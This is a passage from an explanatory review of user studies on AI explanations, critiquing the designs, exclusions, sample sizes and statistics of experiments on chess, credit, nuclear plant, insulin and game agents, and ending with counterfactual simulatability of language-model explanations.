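*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used chess puzzles to compare three of these conditions. Each puzzle required two correct moves and involved a fork, which attacks two pieces at once, or a pin, which traps a piece in front of a more valuable one. In up to ten practice puzzles, an AI assistant recommended the best move after each mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third read explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn," which the researchers call actionable because people can use them in later decisions.

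Everyone then attempted up to five new puzzles without recommendations or explanations. Each puzzle had a single best sequence of moves, so the test measured knowledge of chess as much as knowledge of the assistant. The score for a puzzle was

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

where moves include mistakes. The table gives the average scores after the researchers removed attempts that they did not consider genuine.

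| Group | People in the test | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty explanation | 25 | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable explanation | 25 | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, the actionable group scored significantly higher than the empty group (p = .024), but not significantly higher than the group without explanations. Satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups. Errors followed a similar pattern in the same team's Social Security experiment, where actionable explanations differed clearly from empty ones, but their difference from no explanations was uncertain.

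The result shows that an explanation's content matters, but not that reading an explanation is better than just seeing the right move. The empty group had the lowest test score, so some of its gap from the actionable group may be because empty explanations distracted people or made them overconfident. It is worth including both comparison groups, because a study with only an empty group would miss this possibility, and one with only an unexplained group could not separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of the attention people give it.

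The score also mixes knowledge with speed. A player who makes two correct moves and no mistakes in 72 seconds scores 1/√144, or 0.083, the same as a player who makes two correct moves and six mistakes in 18 seconds. Participants could keep trying after a mistake, so the test also gave them feedback. Reporting the percentage of puzzles solved without a mistake, and the time separately, would make the result easier to interpret.

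During practice, the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that annoyance at reading the explanations may have hidden their benefit over no explanation. This is possible, but both groups with explanations scored higher than the group without them during practice, when the interruptions occurred. Giving the group without explanations the same pause would show whether the interruptions hid a benefit.

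### Dialogue, static reports and user control

The main study by Mindlin and colleagues compared two ways of explaining a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group of participants read a static report with all the explanations for a case. The other chose questions from a list and received the answers in a chat window.

Participants first used intuition to predict the incomes of a set of people. They then learned from explanations and practiced on slightly altered cases. Finally, they predicted, without help, how the model would classify the same people.

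The researchers recruited 200 people online and analysed 107 of them, 54 who used the report and 53 who used the dialogue. The groups did not differ significantly in the first test, but the dialogue group did better in the final one (p = .004). The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen dialogue user had about a 65% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen report user. The p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give roughly .008, which is still significant.

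The report already contained every answer that dialogue users could request, so extra information can't explain why they did better. Choosing questions may have made them think harder, or the full report may have overwhelmed its readers. The study could have tested these possibilities by giving each person in a third group the same answers a dialogue user had received, one at a time, without letting them choose the questions. It also had no group that saw the decisions without explanations, so it doesn't show whether either form of explanation helped.

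Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 dialogue users who improved most with 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more questions, especially about single attributes. This is weak evidence that asking more questions causes learning, since motivated people are likely to do more of both.

In other studies of interactive explanations, users who can adjust an explanation often see more of the model than users who read a fixed one, so they may learn more for that reason alone, according to Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026). In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, they tried to give everyone equal information and vary only who controlled the settings.

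The 64 participants, all students of technical subjects, spent 30 minutes studying a model that predicted an outcome called F from inputs called A to E. Only A, B and C affected the outcome. Participants could choose among ten cases and request as many sets of counterfactual explanations as they liked. For one group, the settings that generated the counterfactuals were fixed. For another, the software varied the settings at random. The third group could use sliders to make each input more or less likely to change, or to exclude it.

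Afterwards, participants identified the inputs that mattered, predicted the outcomes of new cases and chose changes that would reverse an outcome.

| Average | Fixed settings | Random settings | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Seconds spent on each case | 65 | 114 | 52 |

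Measured understanding did not differ significantly between people with sliders and people with fixed settings. Those with sliders explored more, but they found the work more demanding and rated their own understanding lower. The study did not test understanding beforehand, which matters less than usual because participants have no prior beliefs about an input called A.

The study rules out a large benefit from user control, but not a small one. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.6 compared with fixed settings. The model was also simple enough for most people to do well, which left little room for improvement.

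Participants had "equal information" in the sense that everyone could request unlimited explanations, but people whose settings varied could see kinds of counterfactual that the fixed settings would rarely produce. This should have helped them, so it can't explain why they did no better. The result also doesn't contradict the advantage of dialogue in Mindlin and colleagues' study, because choosing a question directs users' attention to something they want to know, while setting five sliders requires them to work out what the sliders do.

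### Unequal time and practice

Explanations take time to read. Suppose users need 40 seconds for each of the controller's decisions with an explanation and 20 seconds without one. If both groups see 15 cases, the group with explanations studies for ten minutes and the group without them for five. If both groups study for ten minutes, the group without explanations sees 30 cases instead of 15.

It is defensible to equalize either the number of cases or the total time. Hase and Bansal kept the number of cases equal and let people read at their own pace, which tests what explanations add when people have as long as they need. Kölmel and colleagues fixed the total time, which tests whether reading explanations is a better use of that time than looking at more decisions.

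A third group can sometimes help separate the effect of time from the effect of content. *Explanation Navigator* compared an explanation alone with two chatbots in an online study. One chatbot only told users when an explanation could not answer their question, and the other also provided an explanation that could. Participants then answered questions without a chatbot about two new applicants for a higher credit limit. The group with no chatbot took 10.1 minutes on average to finish the study, while the two chatbot groups took 15.7 and 16.2 minutes.

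The extra five or six minutes may account for some of the chatbots' advantage over the explanation alone, but they can't account for much of the difference between the two chatbots. Average times were almost the same for both, but the fuller version led to overall scores 14.5 percentage points higher for one type of explanation and 22.7 points higher for the other.

### Questions that teach

Asking people to explain something can help them learn it. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2010), 150 people studied eight robots of two invented types. Body shape indicated the right type for three quarters of the robots, and a less obvious feature, whether the feet were pointy or flat, indicated it for all of them. Half the participants spent 50 seconds per robot explaining why it might belong to its type, and the other half spent the same time describing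 it. Those who explained were more likely to discover the rule about feet, but those who described learned the details of individual robots better.

Asking a "why" question early can hide the effect of a system's explanations. Suppose the first test includes "At water 15 and temperature 360, the controller added water. Why?" This gives users who received no explanations an example of a decision about a dry, hot plant and a reason to look for a rule that fits it. They will probably do better on later what-if questions, narrowing the gap between them and the users who received explanations.

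The simplest solution is to include only predictions in the first test and put the why questions at the end of the final one. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, notes that asking learners for their own explanations exposes gaps in their understanding. This is useful to the tester at the end of a study, but before the learning phase it may also prompt users to look for whatever they couldn't explain. If there is a delayed test, the tester can save the why questions for it or ask only half the participants on the first day.

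Some researchers ask users to explain decisions to themselves during learning. Every group should then get the same prompts, unless the study is testing the prompts. Responding to prompts also takes time, and in *Can prompts improve self-explaining an online video lecture?*, the type of prompt significantly affected how long people spent learning. Randomizing the order of questions within each block for each participant prevents fatigue or practice from always affecting the same items.

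### Exclusions

Some people in online studies click through without reading, and testers reasonably want to remove them. But they risk also removing people who tried and learned nothing, because the two groups can look alike.

In the chess study, the researchers removed test attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or included more than ten mistakes, which left 208 of 371. Some of the 163 removed attempts were probably careless, but others may have come from people who tried hard and had not learned to see a fork. The filter also removed every attempt by 12 of the 37 people in the actionable group, compared with 6 of 31 in the empty group. If the 12 were mostly weak players, the filter made actionable explanations look better than they were.

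Mindlin and colleagues added a random attribute called "Work Life Balance" that had no effect on the model's predictions, and excluded people who used it to justify their choices in the final test. This removes inattentive participants, but it also removes people who didn't learn from the explanations. If one form of presentation left more people believing that the attribute mattered, excluding them would make that form look more effective than it was.

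Kölmel and colleagues used a safer rule for removing participants. Before the learning phase began, they excluded six people who failed questions about the instructions, so the exclusions could not depend on what anyone had learned from the explanations. But some groups had three questions and others had four, which may have made the check slightly harder for some participants.

The tester should write down the exclusion rules before collecting data and base them on checks unrelated to the system, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. The tester should also report how many people each group lost and include a second analysis of everyone.

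### How many people to test

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88% gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, which is a calculation of how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. For two groups of equal size, a common approximation is

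n = 16 × σ² / δ²

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of their scores and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

With a standard deviation of 2.5 items, detecting the one-item effect in the opening example would take 16 × 6.25 / 1 = 100 people per group. Detecting a two-item effect would take 25. The planned samples in recent studies fall in between. *Explanation Navigator* aimed for 53 people in each of six groups, based on a medium-sized effect, and *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) calculated a total of 286 for one of its analyses. A tester who expects to exclude many participants has to recruit more. At the exclusion rate in Mindlin and colleagues' study, a tester would need to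 recruit about 374 people to end up with 200.

Including each person's first test score as a predictor in a regression can reduce the number of people needed. Subtracting the first score from the final score can increase it, because subtraction adds the luck in the first test to the luck in the final one. If the two scores have the same spread and a correlation of r, regression multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², and subtraction multiplies it by 2(1 − r). Mindlin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 in their static group. At that value, a study that needs 100 people per group using final scores alone would need 82 with regression and 114 with subtraction.

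A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Peters and Carman found that 68% of the studies drew conclusions about people or users in general, and that the studies making these broader claims didn't tend to have larger samples. The Karlsruhe result comes from students of technical subjects, and plant operators might have used the sliders differently.

### Differences among people and items

If 20 people answer 12 questions each, the tester has 240 answers but not 240 independent pieces of evidence. Someone who has grasped the order of the controller's rules will get several related questions right. A standard formula for the number of independent answers that would be equally informative is

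240 / (1 + (12 − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. If ρ is 0.2, the 240 answers are worth only 75. The chess study does not say whether its analysis of the 208 attempts allowed for several coming from the same person. If it didn't, the p-values are probably too small.

Items vary too. A group difference may come from two questions that happened to suit one explanation, and a different set of questions might not reproduce it. A mixed-effects model allows for both kinds of variation. For right-or-wrong answers from two groups tested twice, it can take this form:

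log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁G + b₂T + b₃GT + u + v

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, G is 1 for the group given explanations and 0 for the other, and T is 1 for the final test and 0 for the first. The term u is the person's ability, and v is how easy the item is. The coefficient b₃ measures how much more the group given explanations improved than the other group.

In the opening example, the group with explanations went from 5 right and 7 wrong to 9 right and 3 wrong, which multiplied its odds of a correct answer by 4.2. The group without explanations went from 5 right and 7 wrong to 8 right and 4 wrong, which multiplied its odds by 2.8. If we ignore differences among people and items, the explanations multiplied the odds by a further 4.2 / 2.8 = 1.5, and b₃ is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

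The analysis in *Explanation Navigator* included terms for both participants and items. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses mixed-effects models to separate the effect of explanations from the difficulty of cases, the expertise of analysts and repeated exposure. Hase and Bansal instead used the bootstrap, repeatedly resampling both users and items from their data, with some appearing twice and others not at all, to see how much the estimated improvement varied. It varied a lot because there were only a few users for each combination of subject and explanation, which is why the confidence intervals were wide.

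Mindlin and colleagues used item response theory, which estimates people's ability and items' difficulty on a common scale. They chose its simplest form, which ranks people by their number of correct answers when everyone answers the same items. It is therefore most useful when participants answer different items.

The model above also assumes that explanations help equally with every item, which is unlikely for the controller. Explanations that reveal the order of the rules should help with dry, hot cases and make little difference elsewhere. The tester can let the effect of explanations vary from item to item, or estimate it separately for close cases and new combinations. With only two or three items of each type, these estimates will be imprecise however many people take the test. A tester with a fixed budget may therefore learn more by writing more items than by recruiting more participants.

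## When task performance and understanding come apart

Even a fair comparison can give conflicting results, because people who do better on one measure may do no better on another. Matarese and colleagues found this in *Let people fail!*, the experiment that used their nuclear plant assessment. People who learned alone ran the plant about as well as people who learned with an explainable AI agent, but scored higher on the final test. The researchers had expected the people who learned with the agent to know more afterwards.

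### The nuclear plant experiment

The simulated plant had four continuous readings: reactor power, core pressure, how hot the reactor's water was, and how much water the steam generator held. It also had four sets of rods, each with two or three positions. Participants could choose among 12 actions, such as moving a set of rods, adding water to the steam generator or skipping a step. Lowering the safety rods stopped fission, so the core cooled and lost pressure while the steam generator kept its water. Lowering the regulatory rods during fission sped it up, which produced more electricity but also heated the core and used up water. Some conditions damaged the plant and restarted the simulation, events the researchers call anomalies.

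Participants had 30 minutes to work out the plant's rules and their own goals, which were to produce as much energy as possible and keep the plant stable. Of the 55 participants, 22 could consult a talking computer and 22 could consult iCub, a humanoid robot with a childlike appearance. These agents never acted, and spoke only when a participant asked what they would do or why. The other 11 learned by trial and error.

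The researchers had trained the agents' decision tree by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for producing energy without damaging the plant. In both the computer and robot groups, some participants heard the ordinary explanations described earlier, called "classical" in the paper, while others heard the contrastive ones, called "partner-aware", which were tailored to what the participant was about to do. With the self-taught participants, this made five groups of about 11 people each.

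After the learning phase, everyone ran the plant for ten minutes without help, then took a test with open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Some questions were based on pictures and descriptions of the plant in a particular state.

| Stage | Self-taught group compared with the four assisted groups |
|---|---|
| Learning, 30 minutes | More actions, more energy and more anomalies than all four |
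| Unaided operation, 10 minutes | No difference found |
| Whole test | Higher scores than three of the four |
| Scenario questions | Higher scores than three of the four |
| Other parts of the test | No significant differences |

The type of explanation had no detectable effect on test scores, but it did affect behaviour. With the computer, people who heard partner-aware explanations decided faster, even during the ten minutes without help. With the robot, partner-aware explanations were more persuasive. When participants asked why, they switched to the robot's suggestion 65% of the time on average, compared with 47% for the computer (p = .038).

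### Exploration, reliance and practice

Matarese and colleagues think the self-taught group learned more because it explored more. They treat anomalies during learning as a sign of exploration, and suggest that the self-taught participants felt free to make mistakes because no expert was beside them. They believe assisted participants asked many questions and followed the answers uncritically. In every assisted group, the most common type of move was one where participants dropped their own first choice and took the agent's.

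Assisted participants could have run the plant as well as self-taught ones while knowing less about it because they picked up a safe routine from the agent and repeated it for ten minutes. Consistent with this, people whose own first choices had more often matched the agent's during learning caused fewer anomalies when they worked alone. But a safe routine keeps the plant in a few familiar states, so it may not have prepared them for scenario questions, which can describe any state. The self-taught participants had damaged the plant more often, so they had probably seen more of what could happen to it.

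Extra practice is at least as good an explanation. Everyone had 30 minutes, but assisted participants spent part of that time asking questions and listening to the answers. They also took longer on steps where they asked nothing. If each group had 11 people, the published test statistics imply that the self-taught group took between 1.4 and 2.4 standard deviations more actions. People who take more actions see more consequences and cause more anomalies, even if they are no more adventurous, so anomalies per action would be a better measure of exploration. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed number of steps might have produced a different result.

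A study could separate the two explanations by adding a second self-taught group that has to pause for as long as assisted participants spend on questions. Practice would be the more likely cause if that group lost its advantage on the test, while a remaining advantage would strengthen the case that advice discourages people from exploring.

The study also can't show that the explanations did any harm, because every assisted participant could get both suggestions and explanations. People may have learned less because they had an expert to copy, whether or not it explained itself. Copying was reasonable, because the agent ran the plant very well. Matarese and colleagues say that relying on it looks like the best strategy for a high score in both practice and unaided operation. Their advice that AI assistants should encourage people to explore on their own is plausible, but the experiment did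 not test it.

The small groups weaken the result on unaided operation more than the result on the scenario questions. By the sample-size approximation given earlier, two groups of 11 have an 80% chance of showing a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. Either group could therefore have been considerably better at running the plant without the study detecting it. On the scenario questions, the published statistics imply gaps of 1.7 to 1.8 standard deviations, which are hard to attribute to chance. The true gaps are probably smaller, because small studies tend to find significant results only when they overestimate an effect.

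The paper is inconsistent about which groups differed. According to the results section, the self-taught participants outscored both computer groups and the robot group with partner-aware explanations. According to the discussion, they outscored every group except the computer group with partner-aware explanations, and that exception was due to one unusual participant. Either way, the self-taught group outscored three of the four others, so the main finding holds.

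The two accounts differ on whether the self-taught group outscored one robot group or both. This matters because the computer groups took part in Germany and everyone else in Italy, which makes the robot groups the better comparison for the self-taught group. The participants in Germany seem to have known slightly more about nuclear power at the start, although the difference was not significant (p = .078). That should have helped the computer groups, so it can't explain their lower scores.

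### Knowledge of the plant or knowledge of the AI

The paper also describes the scenario questions in two ways. In the results section, they are why questions, in which participants had to give the causes of an action under stated conditions. In the discussion, they are what-if questions about the plant, in which participants had to say what would happen if somebody took a particular action.

If the second description is right, the answers don't depend on the AI. Suppose participants have to say what happens to the steam generator when an operator lowers the safety rods during fission. The correct answer is that its water level stops changing, whatever the agent would have advised. If the first description is right, the question could be about the AI ("Why would the agent add water here?") or about the plant ("Why is it a good idea to add water here?"). Self-taught participants had never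 encountered the agent, so they could answer the question about the AI only by working out what a sensible operator would do.

The rest of the design also suggests that the test was about the plant. During the learning phase, participants were supposed to discover the goals of the task, the rules of the plant and the rules behind the agent's actions. The researchers designed the test to measure knowledge of the goals, knowledge of the task's rules, and the ability to generalise the skills learned. They did not list the agent's rules separately. (The information power formula has a similar ambiguity, since it can count either kind of rule.)

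The result is therefore best read as a finding about learning a task. People learned more about a simulated plant from 30 minutes of uninterrupted practice than from 30 minutes shared with an expert adviser, which matters to anyone who wants to use AI for training. But the result does not show that explanations failed to teach people about the AI, because a participant could have learned several of the agent's thresholds without ever having a chance to demonstrate it.

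A tester can avoid this problem by writing questions in pairs. For the invented controller, the tester could ask what the controller would do at water 60 and temperature 350, and what would happen to the temperature if an operator waited instead. Assisted participants might do better on the questions about the controller, and self-taught participants on the questions about the plant. A single total score would hide this difference.

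### Better performance with the same knowledge

The self-taught participants knew more but did not perform better. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) report the reverse for two groups who learned from different counterfactual explanations: one group performed better than the other but did not know more.

Participants in the online game fed an invented alien called a Shub. They chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, within a budget, and a model predicted whether the diet would make the Shub healthy. Only plants 2, 4 and 5 mattered. More leaves of plant 2 improved the Shub's growth, but only if the diet had at least three leaves each of plants 4 and 5. Participants played on three planets and earned five points for each success.

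The control group received no explanations. The other two groups received counterfactual explanations that suggested better diets within limits the participants set themselves. One group's counterfactuals came from DiCE, an established method that searches for a varied set of alternatives, and the other's came from UFCE, a method that Suffian and others had developed earlier. After the game, everyone said which plants they thought were relevant. The researchers analysed data from 70 of the 101 participants.

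| Comparison | Identifying relevant and irrelevant plants | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE against no explanation | Better (p = .026) | Higher (p = .037) |
| UFCE against no explanation | Better (p = .014) | Higher (p = .000002) |
| UFCE against DiCE | No significant difference (p = 1) | Higher (p = .022) |

Both groups that received explanations knew more and scored higher than the control group. But the UFCE group scored higher than the DiCE group even though it was no better at identifying which plants mattered.

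The most likely reason is that players could get help during the scored game. When a player's choices failed to produce a better diet, a button offering suggestions appeared. Players who took good suggestions could earn points without learning why they worked, so the score reflects the quality of the advice as well as the player's knowledge. Suffian and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a sign of enhanced learning, but a final planet without the button would have been a much better test of that.

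The knowledge measure may also have missed a real difference. Somebody can know that plants 2, 4 and 5 matter without knowing that plants 4 and 5 need at least three leaves each. If UFCE taught these minimums better than DiCE did, its users could have earned more points while naming the same plants. A few what-if questions, such as whether a diet with two leaves of plant 4 could be healthy, would have tested this. The comparison itself is also somewhat doubtful, because an attention check removed 8 of the 36 people in the DiCE group but only 2 of the 23 in the UFCE group.

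### Naming the decisive factor without predicting the advice

One part of understanding can improve without another. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) define understanding a system as knowing how it behaves in a new situation and why, and they measured the two separately.

In one study, 45 people without diabetes were asked to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and used a system that recommended a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. The system was fictitious and followed fixed rules. For example, it recommended a higher dose if the temperature was above 26°C or the person had slept for less than six hours, and a lower dose if the person planned to exercise for more than 17 minutes. Three other factors, including mood and caffeine, had no effect on the recommendation.

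Participants first studied 18 situations, each described by three factors and shown with the system's advice. One group also saw rules, which gave the threshold that separated the actual advice from the alternative. A second group saw two examples of past situations, one on each side of the threshold. A third group saw no explanations. In the test, all participants predicted the advice for 30 new situations and picked the factor they thought had decided it.

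The group that had seen rules was clearly better at picking the decisive factor than either other group (p < .001 for both). But the three groups did not differ significantly in predicting the advice (p = .264). Examples did not help with either. (The paper gives the same F statistic, 14.816, for both measures. This must be a misprint in the case of prediction, where a p-value of .264 corresponds to an F of about 1.4.)

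People could name the cause of a decision without being better at predicting it because the two questions require different knowledge. Suppose a situation lists temperature, mood and caffeine. A participant who remembers only that mood and caffeine never matter can pick temperature by elimination without knowing whether heat calls for more insulin or less. The factor question also came after the prediction, so a participant could predict the wrong advice and then name the right factor.

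The format of the questions probably widened the gap, because guessing shrinks differences in scores more when there are fewer possible answers. A difference of 20 points in what people know becomes 10 points in their scores with two possible answers, and about 13 with three. Each group had 15 people, enough to detect a difference of about one standard deviation. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that if-then rules are not sufficient for predicting the system, but it would be safer to say that they found no evidence that the rules help.

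The participants' comments partly support the researchers' reading. Most of those who had seen explanations said they were hard to apply to new situations, and several wanted to know the reason behind a rule. The researchers also suspect that the material was too intuitive. People without explanations already picked the right factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, which left less room for explanations to help.

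A second experiment, with 45 other people, measured performance. This time the advice was wrong in a third of cases because some of the system's thresholds were incorrect, such as a temperature threshold of 31°C instead of 26°C. During practice, participants found out after each decision whether they had been right. In the test, people who saw explanations followed the advice more often than people who did not, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions (p = .192). A tester who counted agreement with the system as understanding would have concluded that the explanations worked.

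### Describing an agent without predicting its moves

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar split between describing a system in general and predicting its next action. Their 124 participants, recruited at Oregon State University, had no training in AI. They watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent attacked one object on a map, either an enemy fort or tank or a friendly fort or town.

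Participants predicted each attack and gave a reason, then saw what the agent did. Depending on their group, they also saw one of the following:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates.
- Reward bars, which show the gains and losses that the agent expected from each possible attack.
- Both kinds of explanation.
- No explanation.

After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers graded these descriptions on a rubric in which the agent's basic principles were worth 100 points, with small additions for finer points and deductions for mistakes.

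People who had seen both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had seen none (p = .005), and the published analysis implies a gap of about 23 points. But at three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations predicted least accurately of the four groups, and the group without explanations predicted most accurately. Anderson and colleagues think participants with both explanations had too much information to process. At one of these points, a participant with both tried to weigh the tank's health, the status of each object and the agent's earlier preferences, and predicted wrongly. A participant without explanations picked the enemy with the least health and was right.

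Luck could also produce this pattern. If the explanations made no difference and every ranking of the four groups were equally likely, one specified group would come first and another specified group last at one decision point in 12. Over 14 independent decision points, this would happen three or more times in about one study in ten. It is safer to conclude that better descriptions did not come with consistently better predictions than that explanations made predictions worse.

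The rubric helps explain why. It gave 25 points each for recognising that the agent followed a consistent policy, that it tried to maximise its score, and that it attacked enemies rather than friends. A participant could therefore earn 75 points without knowing which of two enemy forts the agent would attack. The remaining 25 points were for knowing that it generally preferred large and healthy targets. Even this knowledge was not always enough to predict the agent's choice, since it sometimes attacked an object that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind. At the two decision points where this happened, no group did better than the 25% expected from random guessing.

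More specific knowledge seemed to help participants predict the agent's actions. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack. This surprised many participants, who expected it to defend a friendly town. The two groups with reward bars were the most accurate at all three decision points involving an enemy tank, probably because the bars showed that destroying a tank earned the agent little reward.

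Participants' descriptions also revealed a flaw in the agent that had no visible effect on its choices. Because of its training, the agent greatly overestimated the harm it would do to its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Participants could predict its moves without knowing this, so a test made up entirely of what-if questions about those moves would have missed it. Only eight participants described the flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars. An engineer repairing the agent would want users to notice such a flaw.

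### Feeling that one understands

People's ratings of their own understanding are the easiest measure to collect but the least reliable guide to the others. In the first experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people who had seen rules rated their understanding higher than people without explanations did (p = .001). But across all participants, these ratings were practically uncorrelated with the ability to predict the advice (r = −.007) and not significantly correlated with the ability to name the decisive factor (r = .192).

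In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this feeling of understanding. They were looking for the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, and then rate their understanding lower. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil had found this illusion in people's beliefs about everyday devices and natural phenomena.

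In one study, participants acted as private lenders on a crowd-lending website. They saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI system's prediction of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The screen shaded each piece of information about the borrower according to how much it had contributed to the prediction. The researchers guided 40 people through the study in person and ran it online with another 107. Participants felt they understood the system less well when they were examined on it.

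The design of the explanations makes such an illusion likely. Each one covered a single borrower, and participants had to work out the general pattern. The model's seven inputs allow 384 combinations, and participants saw 16 requests. The shading also does not show how the inputs affect one another. In the invented controller, similar shading might mark the temperature as very important at water 60 and temperature 350. A user could reasonably think this made sense and still not know that the temperature stops mattering when the water is low.

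People may rate their understanding lower after a test even if their earlier ratings were accurate, because difficult questions can discourage those who understand a system quite well. Comparing each person's ratings with their test score helps to show whether this has happened. If ratings fall mainly among people who did badly, the questions probably corrected an illusion of understanding, but if they fall just as far among people who did well, the questions probably just shook their confidence. Either way, a study that collects ratings only before the test will make its explanations look better than one that collects them only afterwards. Chromik and colleagues similarly criticise one-off ratings for giving people little reason to reflect on what they know.

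### Reading conflicting scores

Before explaining why two measures disagree, the tester should check that they do. A significant result on one and a non-significant result on the other is not enough to show this. Suppose two groups of 50 people use the invented controller, and only one group gets explanations. That group is ahead by 0.45 standard deviations on what-if questions, which is significant, and by 0.30 in running the plant, which is not. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.2. If individual scores on the two measures have a correlation of 0.5, the difference of 0.15 between the two advantages also has a standard error of about 0.2. This difference is no evidence that the explanations affected understanding and performance differently, and they may have helped equally with both.

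The tester should then check whether the task required the knowledge that the questions measured. A user who wrongly believes that the controller checks the temperature first will expect the wrong action only when the plant is both dry and hot. If this never happens during ten minutes of operation, users with this belief should perform as well as users who know the real order, even if their what-if scores are much lower. If the simulation keeps a log, the tester can easily count how often the plant was both dry and hot. If it never was, the tester can add a short run that starts in that state.

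The table gives the main patterns in each group's scores relative to a group that learned without explanations. It applies when the groups had equal practice, the measures left room for improvement, and the questions were about the AI.

| Pattern of scores | What the tester can conclude | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance while help is available, no better what-if answers | The help improves decisions while people have it | Whether the advantage remains without help |
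| Better unaided performance, no better what-if answers | People have become more skilled at the task | Whether the questions covered the situations that people had practised |
| No better unaided performance, better what-if answers | People know more about the system than the task showed | Whether the task included cases where that knowledge matters |
| Better at naming decisive inputs, no better at predicting | People know which inputs matter, but perhaps not the thresholds or directions | Whether guessing hid a difference in predictions |
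| Better descriptions, no better predictions | People know the general principles, but there is no sign that they can apply them | Whether the rubric rewarded statements too general to predict anything |
| Better predictions, no better reasons | People can anticipate the system in cases like those tested | Whether they used common sense, or know more than they can put into words |
| Higher self-ratings, no better answers | People feel that they understand more | Whether the ratings fall after the test |
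| Better unaided performance, predictions and reasons | The explanations improved both skill and understanding, within the range of cases tested | Whether the advantage lasts, and whether it extends to more distant cases |

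## Using what-if questions to judge language models' explanations

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write an explanation of any answer they give. Testers can judge these explanations with what-if questions. An observer reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts how the same model will answer an altered version of the question. An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well it lets the observer make such predictions.

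With a language model, the score measures the explanation more than the reader. The invented controller's explanations came straight from its rules, so a user who read them all and still predicted wrongly had missed or forgotten something. A language model has no such rules to copy. It generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation can be sensible, even true, without describing what produced the answer. A careful reader may then predict wrongly because the explanation was misleading.

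Most studies compare chain-of-thought reasoning, which the model writes before it answers, with post-hoc explanations, which it writes afterwards to justify the answer. The evidence is mixed on whether chain-of-thought reasoning is more informative, though one might expect it to be, since the model can use those steps when it answers.

### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, introduced this test for explanations in ordinary language. In its main example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was asked, "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but GPT-4 said it was not. The explanation was factually sound but misled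 readers about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

Chen and colleagues score an explanation on two measures. Both use only the altered questions that the explanation settles, a set they call C*.

precision = (1 / |C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different questions in C*

Here |C*| is the number of settled questions, h(x′) is the answer the observer infers for an altered question x′, and o(x′) is the model's answer. The bracket is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so precision is the share of correct predictions. The function α measures how similar two questions are, for instance by the proportion of words they share.

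Suppose a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is "all birds can fly", and the altered questions are "Can penguins fly?", "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can bats fly?" From the explanation, the observer expects "yes" for penguins and sparrows but can't predict the answer for bats, which aren't birds. If the model answers yes for sparrows and no for penguins, the observer is right about one of the two, so precision is 1/2. Ignoring the word "can", the penguin and sparrow questions contain three different words and share one, "fly", so their similarity is 1/3 and generality is 2/3.

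Precision measures whether an explanation fits the model's answers, regardless of whether it is true. If the model had said that penguins can fly, precision would have been 1, even though the explanation is false.

Neither measure reflects how many questions the explanation settles. An explanation that settles two very different questions out of ten can have the same generality as one that settles all ten, and generality is undefined if an explanation settles only one. The share of settled questions is therefore also worth reporting, and was about 59% for the factual questions in this study.

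Observers also need some general knowledge to apply an explanation. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use them only if the observer knows that pigs are omnivores. A model that did not class pigs as omnivores could answer that pigs can't use chopsticks without contradicting its explanation, but the observer's prediction would still count as wrong. Chen and colleagues accept this because testing the model on such facts before every question would take too long.

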